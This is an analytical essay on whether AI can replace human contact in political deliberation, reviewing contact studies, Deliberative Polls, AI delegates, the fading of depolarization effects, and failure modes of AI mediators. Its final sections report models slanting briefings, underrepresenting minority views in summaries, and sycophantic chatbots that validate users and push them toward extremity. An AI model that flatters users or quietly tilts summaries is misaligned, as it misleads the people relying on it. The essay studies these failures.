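How much meeting matters depends on how well contact works. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, combined 515 studies and found that contact typically reduces prejudice, even without Allport's conditions. But only 5% of the studies were experiments, so the result may partly reflect less prejudiced people seeking more contact. Paluck and colleagues found just 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. They concluded that the evidence had not yet settled whether contact works.

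Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, was stricter still, and found 41 suitable experiments, counting only the main outcomes that researchers had named in advance. In the 25 that separated the effect of contact from the rest of the program, such as job training, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of people who answer yes from 50% to 54%. In-person contact that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. In Norway, for example, the army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, where they had equal rank, a common task and officers in charge. Those who lived with ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Allport's conditions seem useful but insufficient, since experiments that deliberately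 vary one of them do tend to find that it helps.

Lowe also found that online contact had larger effects than in-person contact, by about 0.25 standard deviations. This could be because people are less anxious online, because researchers ran those experiments more carefully, or because participants guessed which answers the researchers wanted. There were only seven online experiments, but they are some evidence that people needn't be in the same room. They didn't test whether a machine could take the other person's place, since they all connected people with other people, mostly by text.

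One of the seven, by Rossiter and Carlson, comes close to the comparison that matters. Americans either chatted about the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party or wrote an essay about it alone. Three days later, those who had chatted were less hostile to the other party by 0.36 standard deviations. When Zhu and colleagues compared arguing with a chatbot to writing an essay, the difference in feelings was 0.33. That result was just short of statistical significance and was measured right after the conversation, so the two numbers aren't equivalent. Still, it isn't obvious that the effect Rossiter and Carlson found depended on the partner being human.

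Contact clearly has an advantage in building relationships with the people one has met. Lowe describes an experiment in which Iraqi Christians played football on all-Christian teams or on teams with Muslims. Playing on a mixed team made them 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims six months later, but had no detectable effect on whether they went to a mixed social event. Across the experiments that measured both, effects on attitudes to a whole group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects on relations with the members people had met. People don't make friends on the other side by talking to a chatbot, but affective polarization is dislike of a whole party, and contact has less effect on attitudes to whole groups.

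### Twelve minutes with an opponent

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats and Republicans who didn't know each other for video calls of about 12 minutes. In the first experiment, they asked all 478 participants to describe their perfect day to someone from the other party, but told only a randomly chosen 260 of them which party their partner belonged to.

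The people who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer than the people who didn't. They were also more likely to think their own side had those voters' respect. Their ratings of their own party didn't change. The extra warmth was gone three months later.

The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the other party. Describing a perfect day to a known opponent again made people warmer, by 0.41 standard deviations, but neither political topic had a significant effect on warmth. People who had explained what they liked about their own party also felt much less listened to.

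Conversations in which people criticized the other party lasted longest, at about 18 minutes, and people came away from them more convinced that the two sides should talk. In many recordings, people agreed with their partner's complaints about their own party. But fewer of the people assigned to this topic went through with the call, so the ones who did may have been unusually willing to hear criticism.

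*Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports a similar pattern in Britain, where online chats reduced polarization less when the partners disagreed. Contact alone therefore can't easily explain the success of Deliberative Polls, where participants meet to discuss issues they disagree about. Participants in Dallas spent hours discussing immigration and health care, yet they warmed to each other's party more than the pairs who described their perfect day.

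The setting probably made the difference. Santoro and Broockman think their calls may have met only one of Allport's conditions, equal status, while Fishkin and his coauthors believe the Dallas event met all four. People in Dallas also argued about policies, on which they sometimes found they agreed, whereas the pairs on the calls argued about parties, the one subject on which the researchers knew they disagreed. Santoro and Broockman say their results aren't evidence about longer events with trained moderators.

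The experiments' design also limits what we can learn from them about AI. Everyone in the first experiment talked to a real opponent, so the 9 degrees measure the effect of knowing that a pleasant stranger supports the other party, not the effect of talking to a human. People who read an AI mediator's summary may miss this benefit even if the summary is fair, because they don't find out that a sentence they liked came from the other side. A chatbot can claim to support the other party without involving a human opponent, and one that did so reduced hostility somewhat.

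### What a video call leaves out

Gelauff and colleagues, who built the Stanford platform and have good reason to believe that deliberation works online, concede that they "have not been able to replicate" the camaraderie of in-person events in virtual environments. When people meet in person, they get to know each other during coffee breaks, lunches and the night between two days of discussion. Gelauff and colleagues write that, for some events, this camaraderie may be worth the extra cost and time.

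Lunch may matter more than it seems to, because people there talk about their children, their jobs and where they come from, which is much closer to describing a perfect day than to debating refugee policy. If opinions change during the sessions and hostility fades during the breaks, a platform that keeps only the sessions would still change opinions but would reduce hostility less. The Finnish trial is consistent with the prediction about opinions, which moved about as far on the platform as in person. Its surveys also covered affective polarization, so its data could test the prediction about hostility, which Lowe's finding about online contact gives some reason to doubt.

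### Citizens owe each other reasons

Laws bind even the people who voted against them, so many democratic theorists conclude that a majority owes the losing side more than a vote count. They argue for mutual justification, in which each side offers reasons that the other could accept as free and equal citizens and listens to the reasons it gets back. On this view, a process that perfectly predicted everyone's considered opinion and then announced the result would still leave out the justification that citizens owe each other.

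Enríquez, Pei and Pentland want more AI in deliberation, and Enríquez built the Socratic chatbot. But in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, they write that empathy, changes in preference and mutual justification "require human engagement". They would let models summarize, translate and moderate, but would keep them away from formal decisions.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that a human conversation partner can, at least in principle, be held to account for what they say. Somebody who tells a disabled neighbor that benefits are too generous has to see the neighbor's reaction and may have to answer a question. Nobody has to defend the same view when a model puts it into a tactful paragraph.

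The main reply is that in-person deliberation reaches hardly anyone. Suppose a country with 50 million adults held 500 citizens' assemblies a year, far more than any country does, each with 200 members, which Enríquez and colleagues give as the top of the usual range. It would take 500 years to give every adult one turn. If citizens owe each other reasons, the members of an assembly meet that obligation only to one another.

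This is a strong reply to the view that people should deliberate only in person, but it doesn't show that machines should replace the other participants. Software can also bring more people together. In the five weeks before the 2021 Dutch election, a platform that matched people for political chats had about 334,000 visits, according to *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*. The average visit lasted only three minutes, and not every visitor found a partner. Gelauff and colleagues see their platform as a cheaper way to hold "Deliberation Day", Ackerman and Fishkin's 2004 proposal for the whole public to discuss the issues just before an election, but someone would still have to get millions of people to take part.

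### Would people take part?

In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). They showed them short descriptions of tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. Each person saw three tasks that humans would do and three that AI would do, in random combinations. People were less willing to take part when AI did the task, by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They also expected a worse discussion, by 0.29 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations.

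The German participants particularly disliked having AI summarize contributions, organize arguments and combine opinions, which is most of what an AI mediator does. They objected no more to AI fact-checkers than to human ones.

The penalty is fairly small on average, but people who thought AI was good for society and not very risky showed little or none, so the people who stay away would mostly be skeptics. The researchers call this a new "deliberative divide", based on attitudes toward AI rather than the familiar differences in education and income. An assembly could match the population on age, sex and region and still consist largely of people who like AI, which would be especially damaging if it were deliberating on how to regulate AI.

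None of these people had tried AI-run deliberation, and experience may change their minds. Participants who used the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to those of human mediators slightly more often than not. But people have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's 2026 experiment, with 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain, people judged political campaigns that used AI chatbots more harshly than campaigns that used human callers on five of six measures, including acceptability and threat to their autonomy. Willingness to take part was not one of the five. This suggests that people may disapprove of an AI system and still use it, although a campaign call is very different from a citizens' assembly.

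### Sending a delegate

AI delegates remove almost all human contact. On Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues built, each agent keeps notes on its user's views. At intervals the user sets, the agent checks the open deliberations and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It sometimes proposes a joint statement of its own. The agent can do all of this without the user's knowledge.

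By the time Low and colleagues wrote up the results, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions. A weekly email invited users to check what their agent had done, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform itself had revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were also more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The comparison is rough because the interview group had only 33 opinions. If it holds up, agents lose some of the differences between their users, which are the reason for bringing opponents together.

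Low and colleagues leave open whether delegation changes the people being represented. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence. In the experiment, 746 Americans divided budgets among priorities for AI policy, such as limits on government surveillance. Everyone tried three procedures in random order. In one, "direct discussion", they debated the budget themselves. In another, a delegate interviewed them and debated for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget without any debate.

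Most people preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, direct discussion scored 7.6, the delegate 6.9 and the single model 6.1. The researchers report how much of the gap between the best and worst procedures the delegates recovered:

share recovered = (delegate − single model) ÷ (direct discussion − single model)

Their headline figures are 68% for satisfaction and 82% for fairness. But they measured satisfaction in three ways, and the same calculation gives 68% for only one of them and lower shares for the other two.

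| Measure | Delegate above single model (standard deviations) | Direct discussion above single model (standard deviations) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three procedures | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during the procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The bigger problem for the question of contact is that no participant met another human. Even in direct discussion, each person debated four AI agents playing invented characters. The gap between direct discussion and delegation therefore measures how much people value speaking for themselves. They seem to value it for its own sake, because their opinion of how accurately the delegate had represented them explained almost none of the gap. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion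 among humans, but they had just used a delegate and had to imagine the human discussion.

People's own budgets changed by 15.4 percentage points on average after direct discussion and by 13.9 points after sending a delegate. So people can change their minds without being present, perhaps because the interview made them think or because they read the result. Some of the change would have happened anyway, but no group only answered the questions twice, so we can't tell how much. The averages don't show whether people moved closer together, and the experiment didn't measure hostility between parties.

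Anthis and colleagues recommend that delegates supplement human participation, not replace it. They think delegates are most useful in discussions that ordinary people can't join, for instance because a company won't release confidential information. Without delegates, these discussions would have no public input at all, so the lack of human contact is a weaker objection.

### What would show that contact is dispensable

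An experiment could answer much of the empirical question. Researchers would recruit people who had agreed to discuss politics with an opponent and randomly assign each person a human or a language model as a partner, with the same topic, medium and time limit. They would separately randomize whether people were led to believe their partner was human, and explain the deception afterwards.

If talking to a human produced more warmth than talking to a model, whichever people believed they were talking to, humans would be contributing something the model couldn't. If only the belief that they were talking to a human mattered, a model could supply the words, but it couldn't produce the effect if people knew it was a machine. Human contact would be unnecessary only if people who knew they were talking to a machine warmed to the other party about as much as people who knew they were talking to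 a human.

"About as much" needs a number. In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, 9 degrees corresponded to 0.34 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 26. Suppose that a loss of 3 degrees, a third of the effect, would be too much. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the formula for comparing averages in the Finnish trial gives:

n = 2 × (2.8 × 26 ÷ 3)² ≈ 1,180 people in each condition

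Adjusting for people's earlier ratings would reduce this considerably, but a small trial that found no difference would still prove little. The experiment should also measure the party gap and include mixed groups with a briefing and experts, as well as pairs. Otherwise it would show only that talking to a machine can replace a video call with a pleasant stranger.

No experiment can refute the claim that citizens owe each other reasons, but an experiment could test whether giving those reasons in person has practical benefits. Researchers could compare how readily people accept a decision they opposed when its supporters explain their reasons and when a model summarizes the same reasons. If acceptance did not differ, theorists would have to defend the duty without appealing to that benefit.

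## Whether the effects last and reach beyond the participants

In July 2020, ten months after the weekend in Dallas, the organizers surveyed the participants again. Most of the warmth they had gained toward the other party had disappeared, along with most of the changes in their policy opinions. Follow-ups of much shorter conversations, with people or with chatbots, have found the same. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to depolarize a whole country, but a much smaller one for a government that only wants advice.

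### How quickly the effects fade

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies. Some treatments corrected people's mistaken beliefs about the other party, and others had people talk with an opponent. On average, the treatments reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Three-quarters of that reduction had disappeared after a week and nearly all of it after two, according to Rovine's University of Pennsylvania summary, *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*.

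The warmth that chatbots produce seems to fade at a similar rate. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked with a chatbot that played a typical Republican, while a control group debated cats versus dogs with another chatbot. The effect on warmth toward Republicans was 0.46 standard deviations right after the chat and a statistically insignificant 0.05 a week later. Pooling these results with an earlier experiment by the same researchers gave a one-week effect of 0.12, about a quarter of the immediate effect. The remaining effect was mostly among the strongest partisans.

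*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* followed up 1,627 of its 1,983 participants at least four weeks after they had talked with a chatbot that claimed to support one of the parties. The only effect that was still significant was that people whose own party's bot had disagreed with them thought their party was further from their own opinion. The increase in warmth among people who had talked with an opposing party's bot that agreed with them was no longer significant.

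| Format | Immediate effect | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 77 treatments | Hostility down 5.4 points | Almost nothing after two weeks |
| Chatbot playing a typical opponent | Warmth up 0.46 standard deviations | 0.05 after one week, not significant |
| Chatbot opponent who agrees | Thermometer gap down 5.3 points | No significant effect after four weeks or more |
| Video call with a known opponent | Warmth up 9 degrees (0.34 standard deviations) | −0.02 standard deviations after three months |
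| Deliberative Poll in Dallas | Warmth up 13 to 14 degrees | Mostly reversed after ten months |

Nobody surveyed the Dallas participants between the last day of deliberation and July 2020, so their warmth could have lasted two weeks or eight months. The table therefore doesn't show that the effects of a weekend of deliberation wear off as quickly as those of a chat.

The effects don't always fade. Santoro and Broockman cite experiments in which a short conversation with a trained canvasser improved attitudes toward a group for at least three months, and Lira Luttges and colleagues cite one in which talking with a language model durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Santoro and Broockman expected the effects of their own video calls to fade because the calls gave people little new information to think hard about, and because people then returned to the surroundings that had polarized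 them. A Deliberative Poll should give people much more new information to think about than a chat about someone's perfect day, but it can't change the surroundings they return to.

### Dallas, ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues tracked opinions with the combined score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Average score | Before | After | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
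| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About a third of the overall shift remained, and the difference from the control group had disappeared. The shift on health care was small and nearly all of it remained, but a pandemic had begun in the meantime and given everyone reasons to think about health care.

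These averages cover all participants, so they don't show the gap between the parties. The researchers also looked at participants' starting opinions. In the broad middle of the scale, people with more conservative opinions had moved left over the weekend, and people with more liberal ones had moved right. By July 2020, both groups had moved a long way back toward their starting opinions.

Fishkin and his coauthors attribute the reversal partly to an unusually nasty election campaign. But the control group lived through the same campaign, and if it had made everyone more partisan by the same amount, the difference between the two groups would have remained. The campaign must have undone something that only the participants had, perhaps their familiarity with the other side's arguments.

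### The 28-point Biden lead

The participants still differed from the controls in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5% of them intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a lead of 28.2 points. Among the controls, Biden led by 3.8 points (44.6% to 40.8%). Participants were also more likely to say they would vote (91% to 86%).

Fishkin and his coauthors call their explanation a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group did and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. By July 2020 they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, a fact they hadn't learned at the event. The researchers argue that the weekend made people more engaged, and that engaged people are more likely to vote and to choose a candidate who fits their opinions.

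In the October survey, the measures of engagement helped explain whether people would vote, but not whether they would choose Biden. The leftward shift during the weekend did help explain support for Biden, but it raised the probability of a Biden vote by only an estimated 2 percentage points, or 6 among people with middling opinions, while the difference in Biden's share of the vote was 15 points.

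Some of the remainder probably comes from differences in party makeup. The controls who answered in October included about 5 percentage points more Republicans and 3 fewer Democrats than the participants did. If everyone voted for their own party, that alone would make Biden's lead 8 points larger among participants, a third of the 24.4-point difference. The researchers respond that this imbalance hardly changed between surveys. This rules out selective dropout as the cause, but not an imbalance present from the start.

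The better evidence is a statistical model that predicted the controls' votes from their party, opinions and background in 2019. It was also accurate for most participants, but it underestimated support for Biden among those who had started slightly left of center, especially those without a college degree. So something about the weekend in Dallas, or about the kind of people who agreed to attend, seems to have affected votes a year later.

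Even if the whole difference came from deliberation, it wouldn't be depolarization. A lopsided vote doesn't measure how far apart the parties are or how much they dislike each other. The researchers also found that participants' votes matched their policy opinions more closely than controls' votes did, which can widen the gap between the two camps' average opinions. Suppose three Trump voters have policy scores of 4, 8 and 9, and three Biden voters have scores of 1, 2 and 3. The averages are 7 and 2, a gap of 5. If the Trump voter at 4 switches to Biden because he seems to fit their opinions better, the averages become 8.5 and 2.5, and the gap grows to 6 though nobody has changed their mind about a policy.

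A Republican who votes on policy instead of party loyalty has become less tribal, which may be more valuable than a narrower gap. Fishkin and his coauthors also hope that drawing more moderates into politics would give candidates a reason to appeal to them. An event with 523 participants can't test that, because campaigns wouldn't notice so few people.

The online climate event of 2021 had a similar result. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that a year later, shortly before the midterm elections, participants who considered climate the most important issue were 10% more likely than similar controls to want a Democratic Congress, while those who thought climate unimportant were 23% less likely. Deliberation seems to have tied people's votes more closely to the issue they had discussed. However, the researchers asked how important climate was only after people had deliberated, so the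 groups compared aren't randomly equivalent.

### Three months after the online events

The organizers of the 2023 event on democratic reform surveyed its participants again about three months later. Their *Follow Up Study* concludes that the changes "largely persist". For example, Republican support for restoring voting rights to released prisoners rose from 35% to 57% at the event and was 48% at the follow-up, so 13 of the 22 points remained. But the study reports policy changes only where they were still significant after three months, so it can't show how much of the typical change lasted.

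It also gives both parties' figures for six items, from which one can work out the party gaps.

| Share who agree | Gap before | Gap three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 30 points | 22 points |
| Ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 25 | 24 |
| Ranked-choice voting better reflects the public's views | 24 | 21 |
| Keep electing representatives from single-member districts | 23 | 26 |
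| Everyone who wants to vote should be able to | 8 | 12 |
| Make each state's chief electoral officer nonpartisan | 3 | 10 |

Three gaps between the parties shrank, three grew, and the average gap went from 18.8 to 19.2 points. Opinions on these items changed for at least three months, but the parties were no closer than before. As in Dallas, confidence lasted better. The share of participants who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65% to 75% and was still 74% after three months.

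A year later, 430 first-time voters took part in another edition, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data on First-Time Voters* (2024). The organizers surveyed them again before and after the November election. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* reports "some persistent opinion changes" and a greater likelihood of voting, but it is a conference abstract without figures, so it adds little about polarization.

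### The arithmetic of scale

Even a lasting effect on participants would do little for a country if few people took part:

change in the national average = share of adults who take part × average change among them × share of that change that remains

If 1% of adults gained 13 thermometer points, as people did in Dallas, and kept the full gain, the national average would rise by 0.13 points (0.01 × 13). If the gain faded as fast as in the review, only 0.03 points would remain after a week. Rovine reports that hostility between the parties rose by 7% between the 2016 and 2020 elections. If that means about 7 points on the same scale, reversing it would require 54% of all adults (7 ÷ 13) to have deliberated very recently.

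One percent of U.S. adults is about 2.6 million people, enough for 5,000 events the size of the one in Dallas. Stanford's platform has had more than 30,000 participants in total, across many countries.

The formula assumes that participants affect nobody else. They might talk to their families, or a government might act on what they recommend. These indirect effects would have to be far larger than the direct one to matter nationally.

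### Mass participation

Software makes moderation cheap, but Minozzi and colleagues point out that getting people to take part can require cash payments, help from politicians, or both. If each of those 2.6 million Americans received $100, a hypothetical but modest sum for a weekend, the payments alone would total $260 million.

AI might lower another barrier, people's reluctance to talk to the other side. In one experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues had partisans choose between talking to an opponent for three minutes and contemplating their own death for varying lengths of time. Partisans found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplation when the opponent was human, but only 5.06 minutes when it was an AI. The Germans whom Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, so people may dislike AI as an organizer and still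 prefer it as an opponent.

Talking with AI can also lead to human contact. In another of the experiments, 67% of people who had talked with a chatbot playing an opponent then chose a conversation with a real opponent over thinking about death, compared with 61% of controls. If those conversations warmed people by 9 degrees, as the video calls did, the extra 6 percentage points would raise the group's average by only about half a degree. The effect may be smaller outside an experiment, where the alternative to talking with an opponent is usually more pleasant than thinking about death.

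Ackerman and Fishkin's Deliberation Day would hold the discussions a few weeks before an election, so that the effects have less time to fade. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* concedes that doing this face to face would probably require legislation and a large support organization, and favors software for that reason. The effect on civic engagement lasted a year in Dallas, long enough to cover that gap. But if warmth fades as fast as it does in the review, most of it would be gone by election day.

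### Repeated sessions

Two studies tested whether repeating a treatment makes its effects last longer. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood tested repeated treatments over time with more than 5,000 people, and several treatments in one sitting with another 3,500. Neither approach made the reduction in hostility substantially larger or longer-lasting. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared one persuasive message about climate change with three, among 2,588 people over up to ten weeks. Repetition prolonged the effect, but only in the short term.

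These treatments were brief, and repeating a message isn't the same as meeting the same opponents every month. Rovine reports that the review still describes real dialogue as the most effective tool, though one that is hard to scale. An AI system could easily hold a weekly conversation with someone for a year. An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether the effects would build up or people would just get bored.

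### Telling everyone else

The easiest way to reach non-participants is to publish a mini-public's conclusions. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about two dozen citizens studies a ballot measure for several days and writes a page of key facts and arguments, which the state includes in the guide it mails to voters. *Can Voters Trust Each Other* (Gastil, 2022) reports that the review also improves the civic attitudes of voters who learn about it and read the guide.

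Gastil objects that the review has "no economy of scale", because each government that adopts it needs a separate panel for every issue on the ballot. If 50 states each reviewed five measures, they would need 250 panels. More readers don't require more panels, however, since two dozen people can write a page for millions of voters as easily as for thousands. Cheaper moderation would make it easier to run many panels. A bigger limitation for depolarization is that most voters still take no part in the deliberation, and being better informed does not necessarily bring voters closer to the other party.

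*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* suggests that mere exposure may have little effect on polarized issues, or may even backfire. An experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, described in The Fulcrum's *Media interventions reduce political polarization*, provides some evidence against this. Some participants watched a 50-minute documentary about a workshop for conservatives and liberals run by Braver Angels, a group that tries to reduce polarization, while others watched a film about migrating wildebeest. The workshop film reduced affective polarization by up to 0.163 standard deviations.

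That is perhaps 4 thermometer points, based on the spread of ratings in Santoro and Broockman's experiment. If 10% of adults watched the film, the national average would improve by about 0.4 points, three times the improvement from sending 1% of adults to a weekend like the one in Dallas. But the most hostile people probably wouldn't choose to watch such a film at home, and "up to" suggests that 0.163 is the most favorable of several estimates.

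### Advising a government or changing a society

Fishkin and his coauthors argue that the fading of effects does not undermine the main purpose of a Deliberative Poll, which is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds. Afterwards, people forget the arguments and go back to their usual friends and news sources. Their advice to a government is no less sound for that, just as a jury's verdict is no less sound because the jurors have forgotten the evidence a year later.

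The comparison works only if people's opinions at the end of the weekend are better than the ones they go back to. The reversal could mean that the weekend's opinions were never firmly held, or that ten more months of events gave people good reasons to change their minds again. The follow-up surveys can't settle this, because they show that opinions moved back but not why.

Deliberation can also create a political problem. The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks how it affects the people who were left out. If it changes participants' minds a great deal, their recommendations will differ greatly from public opinion, and many people won't feel represented by them. A government that followed the recommendations might also find a year later that even the participants no longer agreed with them.

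An AI mediator that drafts a statement for a town council only has to produce a good text while the council is deciding, so it matters little if participants' opinions later drift back. It might also reach more people than a mini-public can. Tessler and colleagues relate this to what they call Fishkin's trilemma, the difficulty of combining broad participation, meaningful deliberation and an equal say for everyone. A chatbot meant to make a country less hostile has a much harder task, because it would have to reach a large share of adults, including those who least want to talk to it. Its effects would also have to last far longer than most such effects, which vanish within a week or two.

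## How AI mediation can fail

Suppose an organizer runs 100 discussion groups with a human moderator in each. Every moderator has a slant, meaning the amount by which they unintentionally shift their group's average opinion on a 0–10 scale. If the slants are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, they mostly cancel out:

standard error of the average slant = 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05 points

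If one language model moderates all 100 groups with a slant of 0.3 points, it is fairer than more than half of the human moderators, who have larger slants in one direction or the other. But it pushes every group the same way, so the average opinion at the event moves by the full 0.3 points, six times the standard error for the humans. With 10,000 groups, that standard error would fall to 0.005 points, but the model would still move the average by 0.3.

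The example favors the human moderators because it treats their slants as independent. If the organizer recruits them all from one university and they have a slant of 0.2 points in common, that shared part won't cancel out either.

A shared slant can also look like depolarization, even if participants hear no better arguments. If the model moves Republicans 0.6 points toward the Democrats' position and leaves Democrats where they were, the average in evenly mixed groups shifts by 0.3 points and the party gap narrows by 0.6, about two-thirds of the average narrowing in Dallas.

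In Tanzania, researchers could check for slant because facilitators with different opinions led different groups. That comparison isn't possible when every room has the same model. An organizer could randomly assign some rooms a human moderator or another model, but by the formula used for the Finnish trial, detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 1,090 people in each condition. Most mini-publics are far smaller. Testing the model beforehand is more practical, since it can respond to the same recorded discussion hundreds of times. The organizer could swap which side makes which argument and see whether the model's prompts change.

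Using several models helps only if their slants differ. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that language models share some leanings, such as values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The six models in *DeliberationBench* also had very similar effects on people's opinions.

### Briefings that lean toward the first source

A model can slant a briefing for reasons unrelated to politics, such as the order in which it receives its sources. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) sorted 120 American news articles about abortion into 40 sets, each with one supportive, one neutral and one opposed article of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a "concise, factual, and neutral overview" of each set in all six orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Order accounted for about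 7% of the variation in similarity for the supportive and neutral articles, and about 4% for the opposed ones.

The effect is small, and Ma found no significant effect on word overlap or factual consistency. Similarity to an article also doesn't show which side a reader would end up favoring. But an organizer who always enters the supporting evidence first would repeat the same small tilt in every briefing.

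This is easy to detect by reversing the sources and comparing the results. The usual safeguard, an advisory committee whose members disagree, works as well for briefings written by a model as for those written by a person. It works less well if participants can also ask an AI their own questions during the event, as Tessler and colleagues suggest, because the committee can't read thousands of separate answers before people see them.

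### Whose views get into the summary

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what AI summaries leave out. They asked 300 Americans for their opinion on each of ten questions, on topics including tariffs, tipping and refugees, and had eighteen language models summarize the answers. They scored the summaries with a small model they trained on ratings by 4,500 other people, who judged, among other things, how well a summary reflected their own view.

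All 18 models represented unusual opinions less well than the rest. The average gap was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale the human raters used. The gap between randomly chosen groups of opinions was 0.001. In a separate test with 1,000 opinions on tariffs, where people said whether most Americans disagreed with them, the gap was 0.08, or about 0.6 points.

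The comparison with random groups makes the first result look worse than it is. The researchers automatically classified opinions as unusual if they were far in meaning from the others, and any summary that gave each view proportional space would reflect such opinions less well. The test on tariffs partly avoids this problem. Neither test shows how well a careful human would have done.

In tests reported in an appendix to the paper, a comment's position in a list of 500 or 1,000 had no clear or consistent effect on how well two models' summaries reflected it. The paper's abstract nevertheless warns that summaries depend on the order of the comments, and Enríquez and colleagues repeat the warning.

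Speaking order did affect summaries of parliamentary debates. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favored late speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. Order had the weakest effect on GPT-5's summaries. Speakers from left-of-center parties were also represented better, mainly because the summaries left out more of what the others said. The Claude models represented speakers of languages other than English less well.

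The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Among 1,000 short comments, most points come up many times, so a model that skims the middle of the list misses few of them. A speech in parliament may be the only one to make its point. A rare opinion in a public consultation is more like the speech, because if the model misses it, no other comment will make the same point.

Standard scores for summary quality can miss serious errors. Cunningham and his coauthors invented a short debate about spending money on doughnuts. A summary that swapped the supporter's and the opponent's positions scored 0.72 on a common measure of similarity, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. They therefore used another model to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, then compared the result with the original. Under this method the paraphrase scored higher, at 0.56 against 0.50 for the swapped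 version. An organizer could run the same check for every participant.

Asking a language model which of two summaries is better is less reliable. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. Depending on the model, the preferred summary changed in between 24% and 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

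Summarizing each speech separately and then combining the results reduced the order effect in the parliamentary debates, especially with an intermediate step that gathered all the positions, arguments and proposals, but differences between parties and languages remained. Simply telling the model to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't reduce the order effect. The most direct way to check a summary is to ask participants whether it reflects their view and publish the answers separately for each camp, but this works only if dissenters stay long enough to read it.

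### Assistants that agree with everybody

An AI assistant that talks with each person privately can tell both sides that they are right without either side noticing, whereas a biased moderator in a mixed group will annoy someone, who may complain.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, a version told to question their views, or an unmodified version. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal health care as topics.

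The validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less so. People preferred the validating chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants' fairness ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this failure.

The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. The one-sided choice of facts accounted for the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat. An organizer who tells an assistant to stop complimenting people may therefore make the chat less enjoyable without making it less polarizing.

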